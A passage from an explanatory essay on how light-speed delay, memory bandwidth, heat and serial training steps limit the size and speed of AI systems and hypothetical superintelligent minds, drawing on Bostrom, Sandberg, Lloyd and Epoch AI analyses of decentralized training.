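| On the circuit board (ordinary DRAM) | 730 micrometres | 0.1 terabytes a second | 11 joules |

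Dayo and colleagues propose to divide memory into small slices and stack each one directly on a processor. Each slice would hold data that only its own processor uses, so that data would travel micrometres instead of centimetres. Data that several processors share would go into memory elsewhere in the same package, and large or rarely used data would stay in ordinary DRAM on the circuit board. Software would decide where to put the data, whereas a cache does this automatically.

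The proposal resembles the layout of the cortex, where most connections are local and a few run long distances, and like the cortex it speeds up only the work that can stay local. A language model's layers need results from every slice, so the processors would still have to exchange partial sums. For this reason, Ma and Patterson warn against cutting the slices too small. Putting a processor inside each bank of a memory chip would force programmers to divide a model into slices of 32 to 64 megabytes, which means over 2,000 slices for Llama 3 70B. Processors placed next to the memory chips could work with slices of 16 to 32 gigabytes, so the same model would need only nine.

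Dayo and colleagues base their argument on the physical figures and did not build a system to test it. They accept that terabytes of DRAM will not fit inside a chip package because of limited space and heat. Their design would make a small memory very fast, but most of a large memory would remain as far away as before.

### Delay in training

Training has serial steps of its own. The model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the software calculates how changing each weight would improve the predictions, then adjusts all the weights slightly. The next batch can't be processed until the weights have been adjusted. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain size a larger batch helps little, just as polling ten million people instead of one million barely changes the result.

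Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used these delays to estimate the largest possible training run. They assumed a model of 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so an update takes at least 400 multiplications in a row. They found that a multiplication on one Nvidia chip took at least 4.5 microseconds, however small it was. Allowing the same time again for communication between chips gives 9 microseconds per multiplication, or 3.6 milliseconds per update.

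Three months contain about 2.2 billion periods of that length. With one batch of 4 million tokens per period, the model could be trained on at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule is that efficient training uses about 20 tokens per weight, so the model could have about 430 trillion weights. At six operations per weight for every token, the run would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Adding chips could not make the run bigger, because the delays alone would fill the three months.

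The limit on serial updates could restrict what a model learns in three months more tightly than the capacity of its weights does. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, 430 trillion weights could store about 108 terabytes. But if every passage had to appear 1,000 times, the run could include only 8.6 trillion different tokens, which might compress to 3.5 terabytes.

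Other problems would appear earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data in training runs of about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly a hundred times more than the largest run by late 2024. At the growth rate then, developers would have reached that size in about three years.

Both ceilings depend heavily on the assumptions. The size of the largest run grows as the square of

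batch size × training time / (layers × delay per multiplication),

so a tenfold cut in delay would allow a run a hundred times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this was about the most that hardware like today's could offer. Changes to the models could do more. If useful batches grow much faster with model size than they assumed, as one set of experiments suggested, the final ceiling could be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ operations. A run of that size would use more energy than the whole world does in a year. Money would also run out sooner than time, since at 2024 rental prices even 10³⁰ operations would have cost over a trillion dollars. Delay does limit training, then, but probably not before cost does.

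### Training in several places at once

The largest training runs may need more electricity than any single site can supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run that would draw on the spare capacity of 23 existing gas power plants. Data centres near the plants would be connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The paper concludes that such a run is technically feasible.

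Epoch AI's plan limits the delay caused by the distance between sites by giving each site a complete copy of the model and its own share of each batch. A run that reads 15 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million has 3.75 million updates, or about one every two seconds over three months. The sites exchange results once per update, and a round trip of 48 milliseconds adds little more than 2 percent to the time. If every site instead held a slice of every layer, each of the 400 multiplications in an update would have to wait up to 24 milliseconds for a signal to cross the network, adding up to 9.6 seconds to a two-second update.

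Bandwidth is harder to arrange. If a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, every site has to send about two terabytes per update. That takes nearly an hour at five gigabits a second, but 0.04 seconds at 400 terabits a second. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a description of a 400-terabit-per-second network that connects Microsoft's Azure regions so that customers can train one model across several of them. Lockwood also notes that OpenAI confirmed using more than one cluster to train GPT-4.5.

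Sites with slower connections can train a model together by communicating less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates before the sites merge their changes. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that developers have trained a model with 10 billion weights this way, with some loss of efficiency.

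A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets a site keep working while it waits for the others. According to 4o4 AI's *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary of DeepMind's announcement, DeepMind trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Sending that many weights at two bytes each takes between 38 and 96 seconds. Doing this after every two-second update would be impractical, but if the sites merged after every 500 updates, the transfer time would average less than 0.2 seconds per update. The model is still small by current standards, and the result was reported by DeepMind itself.

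Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the scale of training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI considered the method technically feasible even for the largest models, but thought people using it were unlikely to gather enough chips to train one this decade.

These methods work because training can continue with out-of-date information. A copy of the model that is a few hundred updates behind the others can still improve, and the sites can combine their improvements later. But if they merged only after every 500 updates, and each update took two seconds, each site would go about 17 minutes without learning anything from the text the others had trained on. A model writing a sentence can't use out-of-date information in this way, because each layer needs the complete result of the one before.

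## Whether a larger mind must think more slowly

Suppose engineers build a ball of processors, and then another ten times as wide. The larger ball holds a thousand times as many processors, each as fast as before, but a signal takes ten times as long to cross it. Whether the larger ball is slower depends on whether we measure how many operations it performs per second or how long its distant parts take to communicate.

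Each processor still takes the same number of steps per second, but the system's total work per second rises a thousandfold. A thought that requires every part of the system to take account of every other takes about ten times as long if signal delay dominates. A given task may take more or less time than before, depending on how much work it contains and how many of these system-wide thoughts it needs.

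A clerk at a large bank serves a customer as quickly as a clerk at a small one, and the large bank serves far more customers a day. But the large bank will probably take longer to make a decision that every branch must agree on. Premise 5 is about decisions of this kind. The calculation on If Anyone Builds It that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human covers only the local step rate.

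Cooling can also force a large machine to slow its local steps. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a post on Sandberg's blog, considers circuits whose heat output falls faster than their speed. Running them at about 3 percent of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre a thousandfold, which raises the maximum radius of a ball of them from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Each circuit would run about 30 times more slowly, and signals would take a thousand times as long to cross the ball. But the larger ball would do about 30 million times as much work per second, so a designer who cared only about total work would choose it.

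### The delay ratio

Sandberg compared systems by their delay ratio, the time a signal takes to cross a system divided by the time of one local step:

*S* = length / (signal speed × step time).

He took a brain to be a tenth of a metre long, with signals that travel at 100 metres a second and neurons that take a millisecond per step. A signal crosses the brain in a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. The table compares this with three of his other examples.

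| System | Time for a signal to cross | Time of one local step | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| The Internet in 1999 | 3 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 3 |
| Zeus, the planet-sized computer | 40 milliseconds | 1 picosecond | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| A swarm of computers around the Sun, as far out as the Earth | 11 minutes | 1 picosecond | 7 × 10¹⁴ |

If a step in Zeus felt like a second, a message to a distant part would seem to take nearly 1,300 years.

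The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a step. Sandberg gave the Internet a length of 1,000 kilometres, and his ratio of 3 follows only if a step takes about a millisecond. Computers on the Internet take steps of about a nanosecond, which would make the ratio three million. His figure for the brain is also rough. The thin axons that make up most of the brain's long wiring take about 29 milliseconds to carry a signal 10 centimetres, and in a later post he puts the brain's ratio anywhere between 0.1 and 10.

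In 1999, microprocessors had a ratio between 0.001 and 0.01, and Sandberg noted that the problem was growing. In a 2015 post, he put the ratio at about 0.3.

### How large a mind can be at a given speed

A system can act as a single unit at every local step only if a signal can cross it within that step. Light takes 2*R*/*c* to cross a ball of radius *R*, so if each step lasts *t* seconds,

*R* ≤ *tc*/2.

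If every part also has to wait for a reply, the limit is half as large. With nanosecond steps, the radius can be at most 15 centimetres, or 7.5 with replies. With femtosecond steps, a million times shorter, it can be at most 0.15 micrometres. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* also uses the formula to find the shortest possible step for a given radius. A ball 6,000 kilometres in radius, a little smaller than the Earth, needs at least 0.04 seconds per step, so it can take at most 25 whole-system steps a second.

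In *Forms of Superintelligence*, the third chapter of his 2014 book, Bostrom asked how large a brain and a machine could each be if a signal had to get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. That delay would be very slow for a computer, but it might be fast enough for a mind that worked at human speed. The fastest axons carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so with 5 milliseconds each way, the brain could be 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Optical signals at 70 percent of the speed of light would allow a machine 1,050 kilometres across, with a volume of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. That is the size of a dwarf planet and more than 10¹⁸ times the volume of the brain.

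Both of Bostrom's volumes are correct for the speeds he assumed, but few axons carry signals that fast. By the rule that signal speed rises 5 metres per second for each micrometre of axon thickness, a speed of 120 metres per second requires an axon 24 micrometres thick. The thickest that Liewald and colleagues found in their human samples was 9 micrometres. With typical axons, which are 0.7 micrometres thick, a brain would have to be less than 2 centimetres across to meet the 10-millisecond limit. The human brain is much larger, so most of its long connections can't meet that limit.

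Sandberg allowed a human-like mind to be much larger, up to 30,000 kilometres, because he thought the human mind acts as a whole only over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels that far in 100 milliseconds.

A faster mind has less time to wait for signals. At a thousand times human speed, Bostrom's 10 milliseconds shrink to 10 microseconds, so the machine can be only a thousandth as wide, with a billionth of the volume. The table extends his comparison to other speeds. The last column shows how much memory each machine could hold at Drexler's molecular density if none of its volume went to processors, wiring or cooling.

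| Speed compared with a human | Greatest width | Volume in cubic metres | Bits at molecular density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,050 kilometres | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 1,000 times | 1 kilometre | 6 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| 10,000 times | 105 metres | 600,000 | 3 × 10³³ |
| A million times | 1 metre | 0.6 | 3 × 10²⁷ |

A mind 10,000 times faster than a human could therefore span the length of a football pitch. Signal delay does not rule out the speed that *If Anyone Builds It* calculated, except in an integrated mind the size of a planet.

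At a million times human speed, the machine is only about five times as large as Bostrom's brain. In principle, it could still hold around 500 times the rough estimate of all the world's data. If it recorded high-definition video of everything it experienced, at eight million bits for each second of its own time, its memory would take about 12 million years to fill. At the density of a microSD card, its memory would fill in 44 days. The conflict between speed and memory is therefore severe with present storage, but could be mild for a single mind with molecular storage.

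### The same kilogram, spread out or compressed

Lloyd's imagined one-kilogram computer is a purer example of the conflict, because he kept its energy fixed while he changed its size. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. If the designer divides the energy among more circuits, each works more slowly, and the limit on the total stays the same. The limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter if all its energy is used.

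Lloyd compared a computer spread over a litre with the same computer compressed into a black hole.

| | Spread over a litre | Compressed into a black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 2 × 10³¹ bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ bits |
| Time for a bit to flip | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds | 7 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds |
| Time for a signal to cross | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds |
| Delay ratio | About 10¹⁰ | 0.22 |

In the litre-sized computer, each bit flips about ten billion times while light crosses the machine, so distant parts have to work separately. In the black hole, a signal can cross before a single bit has flipped, so the computation is entirely serial. Compression makes each bit flip some 560 trillion times faster and reduces the memory by the same factor. The black hole would still hold nearly five petabytes, over a thousand times the size of Altman's trillion tokens stored as plain text.

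Neither machine is a practical proposal. Lloyd noted that the litre computer would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun, to keep correcting its errors. The black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists do not know whether black holes can compute.

A computer made of ordinary matter would also have a high delay ratio if it ran near its limits. Lloyd estimated that atoms could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. Light takes about 330,000 times as long as one of those operations to cross a litre, so the parts of even a one-litre computer could not all exchange signals between one operation and the next.

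Bostrom mentions in a note that Lloyd's litre computer has enough processing power to run a simulated human brain 3.8 × 10²⁹ times faster than a real one. He adds that this assumes the simulation could run sufficiently in parallel, and that light-speed delays also limit a fast mind. At that speed, if the simulation filled the litre, a signal crossing it would seem to the mind to take four trillion years. For the crossing to seem to take 30 milliseconds, about the delay in a human brain, the speedup could be only about 90 million. A smaller simulation could run faster, but it could use only a small part of the computer's memory and power.

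### An argument about planet-sized minds

The LessWrong post *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* argued that limits on bandwidth and latency would make small AIs much faster and more efficient than large ones, and therefore predicted a community of AIs rather than one huge mind. A commenter asked what was wrong with Jupiter brains, the usual name for planet-sized computers. The writer replied that physics rules them out, and that a computer 10¹⁰ times smaller than a planet would probably be better than a planet-sized one.

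If he meant 10¹⁰ times smaller in volume, a computer the size of the Earth would shrink to a ball about 3 kilometres in radius. Light would cross it in 20 microseconds, so the computer could take about 50,000 whole-system steps a second instead of about 24, but it would have one ten-billionth of the memory.

As evidence, the writer wrote that humans, elephants and whales evolved large brains separately, and that their brains all stopped growing at about the same size, most likely because a larger brain would lose more in speed than it gained in memory. But by Bostrom's figures, a sperm whale's brain is five times as large as a human's. Even if the sizes had been closer, limited energy or the difficulty of birth could also have stopped brains from growing.

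The commenter answered that the demand for memory is plainly large, because people already keep much of their information in books and on discs. He said light takes 22 milliseconds to cross the Earth and called such delays a minor issue for large brains. Reversible computing could keep the heat under control. Light actually takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth, and 22 is close to the time it takes to go from the centre to the surface, but the longer delay would not change his argument much.

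The writer's best reply was that 22 milliseconds seems short only to a mind that thinks at human speed. A mind a million times faster would experience the 42-millisecond crossing as nearly 12 hours. He also conceded that data centres with huge numbers of AIs made sense, and that his argument was mainly against a single global brain.

By then the two had narrowed their disagreement. Physics forbids a planet-sized mind only if it must coordinate all its parts thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain does. The writer had originally claimed that physics forbids any planet-sized mind. The commenter was right that a large, slow mind could be useful, but he did not show that a mind that large could also have the speed people expect from a superintelligence.

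### Fast parts in a slow whole

People pull their hands away from a hot stove before they think about it. Sandberg suggested that people react quickly, even though their brains as a whole are slow, because small systems handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower systems direct them when needed. He conjectured that a much larger mind could have more of these layers and still be unified at the top.

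The *tc*/2 limit gives a rough idea of how fast each layer could run. The smallest units could be balls 15 centimetres in radius that take a step every nanosecond. If each layer is a hundred times as wide as the one below, its shortest possible step is a hundred times as long. The next three layers would have radii of 15 metres, 1.5 kilometres and 150 kilometres, and the last of these would take a step every millisecond. A fifth layer would take ten steps a second and have a radius of 15,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's, which is the size Sandberg thought a mind could reach at human speed.

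With this design, a large mind would not have to react slowly to everything. A unit on one side could deal with a local problem in microseconds, without waiting for a signal from the other side. But the top layer would still be slow, as premise 5 implies. It also could not follow most of what happened below it, because each of the smallest units would take 100 million steps in the time the top layer took one. It would have to work from summaries, so a detail that a lower layer left out could not affect its decisions.

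*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes the same arrangement in a company. If someone steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target, an employee can respond at once, without the company as a whole doing any new thinking about the theft. Managers may have already spent months deciding on the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Such preparation works for shoplifting, which managers can foresee, but it would help the employee less with a problem nobody had foreseen.

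A layered mind would have the same difficulty with new problems that involved several of its parts. Its fast units could carry out habits and existing plans, but a new plan that drew on knowledge from across the machine would have to wait for the slow layer.

### Tasks with few serial steps

Some thoughts need very few steps in a row. Bostrom notes that anything a brain does in under a second, such as recognising a face, can't involve many more than a hundred sequential operations, because neurons are slow. Even if each of a hundred steps required a signal to cross an Earth-sized machine, the machine would finish in about four seconds. These delays would matter little for a job that needed only a few such steps, with a vast amount of parallel work in between.

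Adding processors can slow a computation if its serial part consists of waiting for signals to cross the machine, because the wait gets longer as the machine grows. Amdahl's law leaves out this effect. It treats the serial part as having a fixed length, which suggests that extra processors may stop helping but never slow the computation.

Suppose that a task contains 10¹² seconds of work for one processor, all of which can run in parallel except at 1,000 points where every part has to hear from every other. If each cubic metre holds 1,000 processors, a ball with a radius of *R* metres has about 4,200*R*³ of them. The task then takes

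10¹² / (4,200*R*³) + 1,000 × 2*R*/*c* seconds.

| Radius | Time spent working | Time spent waiting for signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 metres | 7.3 seconds | 0.002 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| 3.2 kilometres | 0.007 seconds | 0.021 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 32 kilometres | Less than 0.00001 seconds | 0.21 seconds | 0.21 seconds |
| 6,400 kilometres | Almost none | 43 seconds | 43 seconds |

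The best radius is about 3.2 kilometres. A machine the size of the Earth takes six times as long as the 320-metre ball, even though it has eight trillion times as many processors. The best radius grows only as the fourth root of the work between waiting points, so if a task had 10,000 times as much work between them, the best radius would be ten times as large.

However, the larger machine could run this task in a region 3.2 kilometres in radius, finish just as quickly as the smaller machine, and use the rest of its processors for other things. More hardware does not make a mind slower at a task that a small part of the hardware can do alone.

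This is the best objection to premise 5. The premise matters when a task needs information from distant parts of the mind and nobody could have moved that information closer beforehand, because delay is then unavoidable. A search for unexpected connections between everything the mind had ever learned would be such a task, since the relevant memories could be anywhere, whereas an engineer's routine calculation would fit in one region.

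### Many small minds

A builder could also avoid a large mind's delays by making many small minds instead. Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which thinks like a human but much faster, from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many lesser minds. Other things being equal, he expects the fast mind to be better at tasks with a long sequence of steps and the group to be better at work that divides into separate parts.

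Bostrom illustrates a loosely connected group with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with a million times our population and the same technology. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at any time. He expects new ideas to appear there very quickly. But he doubts that numbers can replace quality in every field, and asks whether an office full of hack writers could produce anything equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

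*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only slightly sooner than one. The guide suggests that a comparably fast single mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. Groups often contain more varied knowledge and approaches, but one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This reply assumes that the fast mind has room for all the group's knowledge. For questions about memory, that is the assumption most in doubt, because speed limits size.

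Human science offers some evidence about large groups, though people disagree about what it means. A reader commenting on the guide claimed that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. On those figures, adding scientists did not increase the number of important advances. The reader blamed poor organisation and limited attention, since scientists can't read most of what others publish.

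Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were simple, but that later ones needed several precisely placed layers to be publishable. Nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between these explanations, and the first reader had not published his figures. AI copies that shared information better than scientists do might avoid the problem if its cause was organisation, but if the easy discoveries had run out, copies and a single large mind would both face it.

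*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single AI agents with groups of them. Groups did better at financial analysis, where agents could look into separate questions at the same time, and worse at a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones. This fits Bostrom's expectation, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of light-speed delay, because that delay is tiny compared with the time agents take to write and read messages.

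Delay would matter more to a group of very fast minds. Bostrom notes that light is about a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind a million times faster than ours, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight takes us. He expects fast minds that need to talk often to move into the same building. The group would then face much the same limit on size as a single mind, although minds that could work alone for long periods could live anywhere.

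### Acting before the news arrives

Two branches of a bank both have a record that a customer has £100. If she and her husband each try to withdraw it at the same moment from different branches, the branches can check with each other first, which takes time, or pay at once and discover later that they have given out £200. Similarly, the parts of any system with distant parts can either wait for current information or act on old information and sometimes have to undo the result.

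Many mistakes are easy to undo. A bank can recover £100 paid out by mistake, and two researchers who do the same calculation lose only time. But a mind that made two incompatible promises, or released a machine it could not recall, might do permanent damage. It could let its parts act alone except when an error would be serious, and then make them wait for each other. Most of its activity would stay fast, but its most important decisions would be among its slowest.

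*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an essay by an early member of the space settlement movement, argues that light-speed delays would prevent a very large collection of computers from thinking quickly as one mind. The essay says a mind can't "be of one mind" if much of it does not know the current situation.

This standard may be too strict, since people do not meet it either. Sandberg points out that people feel unified even though their brains process events at different speeds, and that they still feel unified after surgeons cut the connection between the brain's two halves. He also cites experiments in which the brain began to act several hundred milliseconds before the person was aware of it. Researchers still dispute what those experiments show about conscious decisions. Even so, a feeling of unity evidently does not require every part of a brain to have up-to-date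 information.

Bostrom treats the difference between a group and a single mind as one of degree. A collective could become one intellect if its members communicated and coordinated closely enough. He considers how such an intellect would function and sets aside whether it would be conscious.

On that view, whether a large machine counts as one mind depends partly on how long it has to decide. An Earth-sized machine with a year to plan a scientific programme could take nearly 800 million whole-system steps, far more than any human committee could, and would behave as one mind. If it had only a millisecond to respond to an attack, its distant parts could not exchange signals in time, and it would behave as a collection of separate minds.

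Small copies still face the conflict between speed and memory if each has to know everything the others learn. The one-metre mind that could record its own experience for 12 million years would fill up in just over four days if it also stored the recordings of a billion others like it. The copies could keep only summaries of each other's experience, or put the full recordings in a shared archive and look them up.
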